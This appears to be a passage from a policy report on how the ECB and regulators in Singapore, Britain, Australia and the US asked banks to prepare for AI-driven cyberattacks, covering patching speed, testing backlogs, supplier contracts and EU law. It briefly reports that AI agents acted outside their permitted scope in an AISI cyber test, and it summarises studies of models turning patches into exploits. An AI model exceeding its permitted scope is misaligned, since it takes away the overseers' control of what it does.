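Besides code scanning, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers detecting and investigating threats and automating the response. The evidence that AI can detect threats is weaker than the evidence for code scanning. In April the security vendor Simbian tested 11 models on realistic records of attacks, and none passed. The best, Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity, according to Security Today (2026). Newer models may do better,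 but a bank that had replaced its analysts with an AI tool in April would have missed much of the evidence of an attack.

CERT-EU warned that AI models may report flaws that do not exist, misjudge how serious a flaw is or propose patches that create new ones. In April the platform HackerOne suspended new submissions to a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in widely used internet software, because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people who check reports and fix flaws. Such reports could also overwhelm a bank's security team if the bank uses AI to look for flaws in its own systems. In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a September review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms described receiving many findings that were technically possible but hard to verify or act on. They said the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people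 around it.

A bank that sends its code to an outside developer may also reveal where it is vulnerable. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes NCSC guidance on risks to sensitive data and software supply chains, and on relying too heavily on automated systems. Running a downloaded model on its own computers keeps the code in-house, but the bank must then secure and maintain the model itself. In August AISI reported that AI agents had acted outside their permitted scope during one of its cyber tests, so a sensible bank will first run agents on a copy of its payment system. Buch set conditions that address these risks, including a thorough assessment before deployment and human oversight afterwards.

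### How precise the letter should have been

Under the letter, each bank had to send its Joint Supervisory Team a plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, resources, roles and a timetable, and cover all six areas. The measures the letter describes are suggestions "for consideration", in keeping with its non-binding status. Buch wrote that scanning "may help" and that segmentation "can support" a layered defence. Her firmest wording was that boards "should assess" whether their budgets and staffing are sufficient. She set no patching deadline in days or hours, no minimum share of systems with multi-factor authentication and no time limit for restoring a backup.

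A bank could therefore satisfy the request to "accelerate" patching by cutting its usual time from 60 days to 50, and another could do so by going from ten days to two. The first bank would still leave a flaw open 25 times as long as the second.

Some of the 13 documents Buch attached as references are more definite. CERT-EU recommends fixing critical flaws in exposed systems within "days, not weeks", and CMORG suggests a similar change, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). It is unclear whether the ECB adopted that standard by listing the documents, so a cautious bank will assume it did, while another may treat the list as background reading.

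More precise expectations would make banks easier to compare, which the ECB will need to do because it promised to analyse all the plans together. They would also make shortcomings easier to prove. *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026), from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF, reported that fixes often come too late and that many firms do not review their network safeguards as often as required. The CSSF could make the second criticism because there was a required frequency to check against. Boards could also budget more easily for a specific target than for "adequately staffed" IT teams.

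However, a deadline set in hours can go out of date within a year, and the ECB has little independent evidence about how many hours attackers need. Systems also differ. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the example of cloud-hosted web applications built on standard software, where flaws may be hard to find but are easy to verify and patch. A single deadline for these applications and a 30-year-old mainframe that settles payments could be reckless for the mainframe or far too slow for the applications.

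Installing updates in haste can cause an outage. The ESRB cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone. Fixed targets can also lead banks to put the figure ahead of security. If the ECB counted only how many patches a bank installs within three days, the bank could improve its score by installing the easy ones and leaving those for the most dangerous flaws until later.

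These are good reasons not to set a single patching deadline, but they do not justify vagueness about everything. Some basics do not depend on how fast the latest model writes exploits, such as whether a bank has an accurate list of its systems or has restored its payment system from a backup in the past six months. The ECB could have set exact tests for these in July without much risk of being wrong, and the widespread deficiencies that Walker reported gave it reason to. For measures that depend on the attacker's speed, it could let each bank choose its own target but tell all banks to measure their results the same way.

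### What the ECB gave in return

The ECB also made room for the extra work by postponing the IT Risk Questionnaire by five months, to February 2027. Buch offered to consider adjusting other supervisory work case by case. This may include a bank's remaining work on earlier recommendations, if that work falls outside the six areas but would occupy the same IT risk staff.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, though only the questionnaire extension is certain. Two banks with similar workloads could receive different relief from their supervisory teams, because the letter gives no criteria for the other adjustments. The extension also forces the ECB to start comparing the plans before it receives the new questionnaire answers.

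### A vague expectation, rewritten

Segmentation shows how an expectation can be precise without relying on a model. Buch wrote that it can support layered defence, along with finer division of the network "where feasible" and zero trust. A bank could respond by installing one more firewall and describing it at length. A testable version might read as follows. It is an illustration, not ECB wording, and the dates and time limits are placeholders:

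> By 31 March 2027, the bank lists every server that processes payments and every network connection each server needs, with a reason and a responsible manager for each connection. The bank blocks all other connections to those servers. Every three months, staff who do not run the network try to connect to each payment server from every other part of the network, including an ordinary employee's computer and each supplier's connection. If a connection that is not on the list succeeds, the bank blocks it within two working days or, if it cannot, records the reason, the substitute protection and the name of the manager who accepted the risk. The bank reports how many connections it tested, how many unlisted ones succeeded and how long it took to block them.

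Suppose a bank has 40 payment servers and 25 other network segments. Testing each server from each segment means checking 1,000 routes, which ordinary network software can do. If the bank finds 12 open routes that should be closed, it knows which ones to block, and its supervisor can compare that number with the next quarter's. Access to Mythos would give a bank no advantage in this test. A small bank whose supplier runs its payment system could ask the supplier to do the testing and share the results.

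The test does not show whether the permitted connections are safe. An attacker who takes over a computer that legitimately sends payment orders could still use its connection. A bank could also improve its result by adding unnecessary connections to the approved list. To discourage this, the supervisor could ask how many connections are on the list and why the bank added any since the last test.

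## Patching deadlines and software that banks do not control

Faster patching is the hardest of Buch's requests to meet. A bank can close an unused network connection at any time, but it cannot install a patch until somebody has written one, and it should test the patch first. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon that support the request. In 31% of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, making this the most common route for the first time, ahead of stolen login details at 13%. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

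### The old timetable and the new one

For years, a researcher who found a flaw reported it privately to the software maker and usually kept quiet for up to 90 days while the maker wrote a patch. Google's security team Project Zero popularised this arrangement, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Once the maker released the patch, attackers could see roughly where the flaw was, but writing an exploit still took time, which banks used to test and install the patch.

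A bank that patched every month was usually early enough, because attackers often took at least that long to exploit a vulnerability. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic, that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

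According to the ESRB, a model can turn a patch into an exploit the same day, and the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks falls from weeks to hours. For example, a supplier might release a patch on Tuesday morning and an attacker might have an exploit by that afternoon. If the bank doesn't finish testing the patch until Thursday, it has a known vulnerability for two days that it cannot safely close. The ESRB calls this period an "unpatchable time window".

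The private stage is also becoming less reliable, because it depends on nobody else finding the flaw. In May 2026 the organisations that distribute Linux agreed to keep a serious vulnerability, later named Dirty Frag, secret for five days while they prepared patches. An outsider published details of how to exploit part of it the same day, before any of them had a patch ready, so a deadline for installing patches could not have protected banks at that point.

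### Where the 30 minutes came from

Elderson's best-known figure comes from a Financial Times interview, which Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) summarised on 24 May. According to the Financial Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, he said it "seems" possible to work out the vulnerability behind a patch "not in weeks but maybe in 30 minutes". He named no source, and in the ECB's own interview eleven days earlier he had spoken only of hours "or even faster".

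He was also talking only about finding the flaw, and exploiting it is a further step. FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* quoted his full sentence, including its hedges, but blurred this distinction in its own summary by describing vulnerabilities as "identified and exploited within minutes".

The number matches an experiment by the security researcher Himanshu Anand, which The Decoder covered. Anand took a patch for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and produced a working exploit in half an hour, with AI doing most of the work. The exploit could only crash a test application on Anand's own machine. Elderson may have had this experiment in mind, but one crashed web application is weak evidence for a rule about payment systems. Crisanto and colleagues give a similar figure, 29 minutes, but it is the average time criminals took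 in 2025 to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the network.

Xiao and colleagues published better evidence on 8 June. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. The model took about 12 minutes to produce its first crash, which proves that it had located the flaw, and just under an hour to produce its first working exploit. It had eight exploits after roughly 12 hours. With 21 patches for the Windows kernel, where it had no source code to read, the first crash took 31 minutes. It eventually used eight of those patches to build exploits that gave full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

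Thirty minutes is a fair estimate of how quickly a very good model can locate an easy flaw. A working exploit takes longer, and for more than half of these patches the model never produced one. The tests also left out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox tests did not use the whole browser, so the model did not have to get past all its protections, and only someone who already has an account on the machine can use the Windows flaws. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model, so independent confirmation would be useful.

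A bank should therefore assume that attackers will have exploits for some flaws on the day the patches are released, and it cannot easily tell which ones. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Banks that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on estimates of what human attackers would manage to exploit. The Mythos Preview result supports Elderson's complaint about flaws "once thought minor", though triggering a flaw is only part of exploiting it.

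### A backlog in numbers

The case for speed assumes that banks can patch faster, but their capacity to test patches can limit them. Suppose a bank's staff can test 50 patches a week and suppliers send 40, so the staff keep up. Then AI models start finding more flaws, and suppliers send 120 patches a week, more than the staff can test.

The bank now falls behind by 70 patches every week. After four weeks it has 280 untested patches, and a patch that joins the end of the queue will wait 5.6 weeks, even though the testing team has not slowed down. Telling this bank to "accelerate" will not help unless it also gets more testers, better test software or fewer patches to test.

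The number of reported vulnerabilities could plausibly triple. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, noted that the security company Palo Alto Networks usually reported fewer than five vulnerabilities a month but published 26 in May 2026. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that identifying more vulnerabilities may cause bottlenecks at firms, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*.

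Most banks would respond with a fast lane for internet-facing systems, as Buch suggested. Suppose 30 of the 120 weekly patches are for such systems. The bank tests those 30 immediately and has 20 tests a week left for the other 90. The backlog still grows by 70 a week and reaches 280 after a month, but it now contains only patches for internal systems. At 20 tests a week, it will take 14 weeks to clear instead of 5.6.

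Patching internet-facing flaws first is usually the right choice, because an attacker can reach them from anywhere. But it does not reduce the number of flaws left open. An intruder who gets inside by another route, perhaps with a stolen password, will find internal systems missing three months of patches. Faster patching also works only if it is reserved for a small number of flaws. If the bank treats every minor flaw as urgent, the serious ones will again have to wait their turn.

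More testing capacity solves the problem. The bank must test 120 patches a week to stop the backlog growing. To also clear the backlog of 280 within eight weeks, it must test 155 a week, about three times what it could test before. Automated tests can provide part of that capacity, and so can testing ten patches for the same server together, although when a batch fails somebody has to work out which patch caused the failure.

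The ESRB identified another bottleneck before testing starts. Banks commonly assess the risk of each vulnerability separately, considering the system it affects. That was manageable when serious flaws were rare. A bank could save time by deciding in advance that patches for any serious flaw in, say, its remote-access software go straight to testing without a meeting.

### Can a demand for speed cause outages?

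A bank under pressure might skip testing altogether. Suppose that one in 200 tested patches causes an outage and one in 50 untested ones does. These rates are also invented, but they make the choice visible:

| What the bank does with 120 patches a week | Outages per week | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 50 and holds the other 70 | 0.25 | 70 |
| Tests 50 and installs the other 70 untested | 1.65 | None |
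| Tests all 120 | 0.6 | None |
| Installs all 120 untested | 2.4 | None |

The bank would have about 125 outages a year if it skipped every test and about 31 if it tested every patch, compared with ten when it received 40 patches a week and tested them all. Outages triple even with full testing because the bank changes its systems three times as often. Critics are right that faster patching disrupts services, and the ESRB also warns of outages and reversed updates in critical systems.

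Critics usually cite CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. Elderson himself used the incident in June 2026 as an example of how a technical failure can stop a financially sound firm from operating.

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence of the damage a bad update can do, but weaker evidence against faster patching by banks. The update contained new instructions for recognising attacks, not a repair for a vulnerability, and CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once. Even customers who had chosen to run an older version of the software received it, so they could not test it first. If a bank had been able to try the update on ten computers, it would have seen the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later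 introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

Delaying a patch is also risky. Elderson also described the 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of ICBC, the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted settlement in the market for US government bonds, and the bank reportedly had to send a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. Security researchers linked the attack to a Citrix device that lacked a patch released about a month earlier.

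The invented rates can be used to illustrate a rule for choosing between these dangers. Skipping the test raises the chance of an outage by 1.5 percentage points. If a successful attack would cost the bank 20 times as much as an outage, skipping the test is the better choice once the chance of an attack during the wait exceeds 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. The chance may well be higher than that for a login page that anyone on the internet can reach, and is probably lower for an archive that only three employees can open. But the calculation treats each outage as a separate event, so it does not work for a CrowdStrike-style failure that stops everything at once.

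### Staged rollout and temporary protection

A bank can make large failures much less likely by never installing a patch everywhere at once. It might start with five of its 500 branch computers, wait an hour, continue with 50 and then do the rest. If the patch is faulty, five employees lose their computers for the morning. For a payment system with only two copies, the bank can patch the standby copy, switch payments to it and keep the unpatched copy ready in case the patched one fails.

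Staging a patch need not take as long as banks and their suppliers now allow. Xiao and colleagues used Microsoft's Autopatch service as a comparison because it is probably relatively fast. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. A bank that completed the same stages within a day would keep most of the protection that staging provides against faulty patches, but it would miss faults that appear only under special conditions, such as heavy month-end processing.

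Other controls can protect a system until its patch is ready. The bank can take the system off the internet, let only a few named computers connect to it, switch off the vulnerable function or block the kind of request that triggers the flaw. It can do most of this within hours and undo it just as quickly. On old systems that will never receive a patch, these controls become permanent.

Temporary controls are less certain than a patch. About a week before Dirty Frag, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, another Linux flaw, which administrators could block by disabling one component. Dirty Frag gave attackers the same complete control through different components, so it worked even on machines where that component was disabled. A bank that relies on a temporary control has to keep checking that the control still covers the known methods of attack, and needs a date for replacing it with the patch.

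Supervisors can help banks patch faster by changing what they count as a failure. The ESRB pointed out that rules requiring banks to assess, test and approve every change also slow their defences. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, has argued that supervisors should tolerate more planned downtime and see it as a sign of responsible security, according to Crisanto and colleagues. This seems reasonable. If the ECB wants emergency patches installed the same day, it should not mark a bank down for closing its app from two to four in the morning to install one. The ECB would still be right to object if the bank had no tested way to reverse the change.

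### Are banks the wrong addressee?

The discussion so far assumes that a patch exists. But banks run a lot of software written by other companies, which build on open-source components that volunteers may maintain in their spare time. Usually only the people who maintain the code can fix it, so on this view the ECB should have written to them rather than to the banks.

Disclosure figures give the objection some support. According to UK Finance, Anthropic identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, across 281 projects. Some candidates will turn out to be harmless, but no bank, however large its security team, could have installed patches for vulnerabilities that the projects had not been told about.

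Commercial suppliers add further delays. Wong (2026) reports in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that FIS, a US company that supplies software to banks, is moving to monthly security patches and more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity. If an open-source project publishes a fix for a component inside a supplier's product, attackers can study the fix that day. The supplier might not include it until its next monthly release, up to 30 days later. A bank that then takes a week to install the release meets a seven-day deadline but has been exposed for up to 37 days.

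A supervisor who measures only the last seven days will miss most of the exposure. The supervisor would learn more by recording three dates for each serious flaw: when the repair first became public, when the supplier delivered it, and when the bank installed it. The bank would answer for the time it took to install the repair, and the supervisor could see which suppliers delay many banks.

A bank often does not know that it uses the component. When a severe flaw in the free logging tool Log4j became public in December 2021, companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the tool. DORA requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts, but the ESRB warned that these registers may not show suppliers' suppliers or open-source components, and that some financial firms do not have to keep one.

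Buch anticipated the objection and rejected it, writing that banks remain "fully accountable" for risks from technology services they outsource. This repeats Article 28 of DORA, which makes a bank that uses outside technology services fully responsible for its own obligations at all times. The rule makes sense because customers have a contract with the bank and usually do not know who supplies its software. If outsourcing a system also transferred responsibility for it, banks would have an incentive to outsource the systems they found hardest to protect.

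Accountability in this sense covers the bank's own decisions, not the supplier's mistake. The bank chose the product, decided what to connect it to and can restrict it when a flaw becomes known. A supervisor can fairly ask whether the bank knew it was running the product, how quickly it limited access and whether it pressed the supplier for a repair. If the bank did all of that and the supplier still took three weeks, the supervisor has no reason to blame the bank, except perhaps for choosing a supplier with a record of slow repairs.

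### What a contract can secure

Buch wanted banks to write rapid patching into their contracts and service levels. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 of DORA already requires contracts to include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and an adequate transition period if the bank leaves. It sets no time limit for patches, so the bank has to negotiate one.

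A useful clause would oblige the supplier to:

- tell the bank within a day when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product;
- deliver repairs for critical flaws within a fixed number of days, separately from new features;
- provide a list of the components in each product, including open-source ones;
- describe a temporary protection whenever the repair will take longer.

Security patches are smaller and easier to test when vendors release them separately from new features. In the earlier example, a bank that can test 50 updates a week might manage 80 if each one changed less.

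A large bank can probably get such terms from a medium-sized software company. A savings bank with 200 employees will have to accept Microsoft's standard terms unless it negotiates jointly with other banks. A penalty for late delivery gives the supplier a reason to hurry, but it does not protect accounts until the flaw is patched.

Free open-source software usually comes with no contract, so a bank has nobody to penalise. But anyone may read and change the code, so a bank with good programmers can write the repair itself and offer it to the project, which it cannot do with a supplier's closed product. It can also pay maintainers or lend them staff. Such help may be the cheapest security a bank can buy for a component that thousands of firms use, although its competitors benefit just as much.

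### Direct oversight of critical providers

Some suppliers are too important to leave to individual contracts, because one flaw at such a provider can expose hundreds of banks on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reported that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board, warned G20 finance ministers in August that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence across the financial system because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

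DORA puts the most important providers under direct EU oversight. The EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets designate these providers, and one of the three leads the oversight of each. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and FIS. CrowdStrike, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on it.

The lead agency can demand information, inspect the provider and make recommendations. Under Article 35 of DORA, these recommendations can cover how a provider rolls out patches and updates. The agencies could therefore press FIS to release updates more often than monthly, with more authority than most individual banks have.

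Their enforcement powers are limited. A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A provider can reject a recommendation without facing these penalties, but it must say within 60 days whether it will comply or explain why not, and the agency can make a refusal public. As a last resort, supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would burden the customers for the provider's bad patching, and a bank that runs most of its systems in one company's cloud may need years to leave.

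### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has also started to regulate software makers. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, whoever buys it, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix new vulnerabilities without delay. They must normally support a product for at least five years, provide free security updates and, where technically feasible, keep those updates separate from new features. They must also list the product's components. The maximum fine for breaching the essential requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

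This would legally entitle a small bank to much of what it could not have negotiated. One duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. They must also inform affected users. A bank that hears about an attack a few days before the patch arrives can at least isolate the product.

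The Act does less about the risk that a patch will reveal the flaw it fixes. Manufacturers must publish information about a flaw once they have released an update, but they may wait until users have had the chance to install it if publishing sooner would be too risky. Waiting helps less than it did when attackers relied on these descriptions, because Mythos Preview found many of the Windows flaws by comparing the old program with the new one, and Microsoft's short public notices were only part of the information it had.

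The Act also leaves gaps that matter to banks. Its "without delay" requirement does not specify a number of days. It does not cover online services that are not part of a product, which include many of the systems banks rent, or open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support such open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. However, a company that builds an open-source component into its own product must check the component carefully, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it has written. This could gradually bring more help to volunteers who currently receive mostly bug reports.

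The Act's larger weakness is timing. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview by the middle of 2027, at least half a year before the Act's main duties start. Even then, those duties will cover products already on the market only if their makers substantially modify them. A bank that bought its main accounting system in 2015 may never benefit. When it renews the support contract in 2027, it can ask the supplier to accept the Act's repair and update duties for the old system. If the supplier refuses, the bank would have a good reason to replace the system sooner.

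## How supervisors outside the euro area made the same demand

On 17 April 2026, almost four weeks before the interview with the ECB's Elderson, Singapore's financial regulator asked banks to defend themselves against a model they could not use. Australia's two main financial regulators had followed by 8 May, and the British authorities published a statement on 15 May. In the United States, where some large banks already had Mythos Preview, officials called bank chiefs to a meeting. Comparing these countries helps to show whether supervisors can write useful expectations for banks that lack the model.

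### Singapore

On 15 April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned organisations of all kinds that these models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws from months to hours. Two days later, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, sent its own advisory to every financial institution.

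*MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (Genesan, 2026), a summary for the compliance firm Waystone, lists six measures and mentions no deadline. Firms should check basics such as multi-factor authentication and segmentation, review whether their patching is fast enough, and keep backups that nobody can alter. They should also explore AI for defence, share information and keep track of new models. If a firm cannot install a patch yet, MAS suggested "virtual patching", which blocks the requests that would trigger the flaw. Nearly all of this reappeared in Buch's letter almost twelve weeks later.

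The advisory noted that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, but MAS was more concerned that other developers would release similar models without restrictions. Days later, a spokesperson said that financial institutions must "redouble efforts" on their defences, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears* (2026).

Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 5 May that the government did not have access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did (MDDI, 2026). Officials therefore used published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with AI developers to judge the risk, and worked with partners who had the model. The ministry also said it did not assume it would always get early access to frontier models. It thought the focus on Mythos was misplaced, because GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was more widely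 available.

Of these authorities, only MAS has also proposed binding rules on many of the same points. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2026) dates the proposal to 10 June. Banks would have to keep a full inventory of their technology, including open-source components and cryptography, test every change to a critical system before installing it, and hold offline or unalterable backups. The rules would take effect 12 months after MAS publishes the final version. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management* attributes several of the changes to past failures, such as badly managed updates, and does not present the package as a response to frontier AI.

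An existing MAS limit on downtime could make faster patching harder. Each critical system is allowed four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months, and MAS now wants to make clear that partial and intermittent disruptions count. If three faulty patches each interrupted a bank's payment system for 90 minutes, the total of 4.5 hours would break the rule. A nervous manager may prefer to wait, because a failed patch counts against the limit immediately, while an unpatched flaw counts only if someone exploits it. The proposed testing rule would at least stop the bank from skipping tests to save time.

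More specific guidance may follow. On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (MAS and ABS, 2026) announced a taskforce that includes the stock exchange and the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB. It will try out AI security tools and draft guidance on new controls.

### Britain

The first public message in Britain came on 22 April, when the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), an industry body that the Bank of England convenes, declared the financial sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But three weeks later the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in a joint statement that firms which had underinvested in basic security would become increasingly exposed.

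The statement went to all regulated firms and to market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses. It covered governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery, which is close to Buch's list. The authorities said firms should fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", take account of systems that no longer receive support, and consider whether they have suitable insurance. They set no deadline, did not ask for a plan, and said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2026) nevertheless read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

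The authorities did not mention access, although the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, knew it was a problem. Two weeks later he said that British banks still could not use Mythos. He said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, but the matter had become caught up with the US administration (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). However, OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to nine British banks, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), so the access gap was probably narrower than the headlines suggested.

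By July a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos. Most were the UK operations of US lenders, according to Rees, a government AI adviser, in a report carried by Euronext. The joint statement applied to them and to their British competitors in the same words.

The most concrete British guidance came from an industry group, CMORG. Its guidance of 4 June suggested that firms might need to cut repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman. It also recommended that firms set targets for repairs, report their performance against them, and replace periodic security checks with continuous ones (Financial Institutions News). An industry group can publish a figure like "hours" with less risk than a regulator can, because firms are less likely to treat it as a rule. But because the guidance says only that firms "may need to" cut repair times,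 a bank that takes three weeks has not clearly departed from it.

TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* gives 2 September as the date the FCA published what it had learned from firms testing frontier models. The main difficulty was organisational readiness, and several firms described the models as a stress test of their existing security. The FCA encouraged firms to ask whether they could check findings, test patches and approve urgent changes fast enough. These questions are for banks with a powerful model, but supervisors had been asking very similar ones of banks without access. The review relies on firms' own accounts and does not identify the models, so it cannot show how Mythos users in particular fared.

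### Australia

On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises, mostly about their own use of AI. In a shorter passage, it named Mythos and called on them to patch promptly, close vulnerabilities and attend to basic security. APRA based the letter on a late-2025 review of large firms, which found that their repair schedules did not consistently match the faster threat. APRA proposed no additional requirements, but threatened enforcement against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

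The securities regulator, ASIC (2026), followed on 8 May with an open letter to licensed financial firms and market participants. The letter listed twelve steps, from reducing what untrusted networks can reach to preparing for the difficulties of daily patching. ASIC asked firms to have their boards discuss the letter. It described the steps as "not new expectations" and set no date for completing them.

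ASIC's press release came closest to Elderson's argument about access, five days before he made it. It urged firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their basic defences, and the letter itself stated that strong cyber resilience "is not built on novel tools". The letter created no new duties, but ASIC could point to a case that showed directors the penalties for failing to meet existing ones. A court had ordered FIIG Securities, an Australian investment firm, to pay A$2.5 million over cybersecurity failures, and its judgment required cyber risk management to be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the business.

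Neither Australian letter disclosed whether any local bank had Mythos. The US export order in June then raised the question of whether a bank could lose access to a model. Therese McCarthy Hockey, an APRA board member, warned of a "sovereign access risk", meaning that a foreign government's decision could cut off a model on which a bank's defences depend (Croft (2026), in *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights*). On this view, a bank that gains access to a model also becomes dependent on it, and needs defences that would still work if the model suddenly became unavailable.

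Croft also reports that APRA asked large lenders to share tools and insights with smaller ones. He attributes the request to the April letter, which does not contain it, but Commonwealth Bank of Australia did say it would share what it knew. In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine meetings with more than 380 firms and suppliers. Their paper *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants saw promise in defensive AI but did not regard it as a substitute for basic security. It adds that firms may need an exemption from competition law to share commercially sensitive information.

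### The United States

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair called an unscheduled meeting with Wall Street's most senior executives (NTU's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a warning shot*, 2026). The Bank of Canada also held an emergency session, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that Wall Street banks had started testing the model internally by 13 April.

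A meeting can make a bank's chief executive act within hours, but it produces no public document, so a savings bank in Ohio that was not invited learns only what newspapers report. US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, and Pape described the ECB's July letter as a preview of what they might eventually demand.

Later US statements were more general than the foreign letters. On 29 September Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that boards and managers should actively work to prevent cyber incidents, and that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). Federal agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

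### Did US authorities ask for too little?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought US authorities were demanding too little of banks in general, unlike some European critics, who thought supervisors were demanding too much of banks without Mythos. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she complained that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for the model. She wanted stronger rules on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, overseeing suppliers and sharing threat information, and she asked for answers to eight questions by 16 June.

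Warren's main legal complaint was about a rule that two US bank regulators proposed in October 2025, before Mythos existed. The rule would narrow what counts as an "unsafe or unsound practice", the finding that lets examiners use some of their strongest powers. Examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely, not just possible or plausible, that it would cause material harm to the bank's finances.

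A hypothetical case shows why the wording matters. Suppose an old server gives attackers a 10% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and the bank could replace it for $2 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year, 25 times the cost of replacing the server. But a 10% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, and a very large bank might absorb the $500 million without material harm to its finances, even if its customers could not make payments for a week. The ECB has more room to intervene because it can act on unsound risk management without first showing that an attack is likely.

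The higher threshold protects banks from examiners who criticise paperwork that has little to do with safety. For cyber risk, though, it would make examiners wait for proof that often doesn't appear until a bank is attacked.

Warren also objected to staff cuts, including the loss of almost a third of the workforce at the US cybersecurity agency, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for flaws. She was arguing against a deregulation programme she already opposed, and her letter does not show that it had made banks less secure. Her complaint about the meeting is also weaker than it looks, because examiners may have pressed banks in private. The rule is more serious because it would limit private supervision too. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she later urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

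It was unclear whether the Treasury had Mythos. Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked Bessent in a letter whether the department had access to such models for testing. Only a few large US banks had Mythos. In May, small US banks had neither the model nor a formal list of what their supervisors expected, while small banks in Singapore at least had a list.

### Does access change what supervisors can ask?

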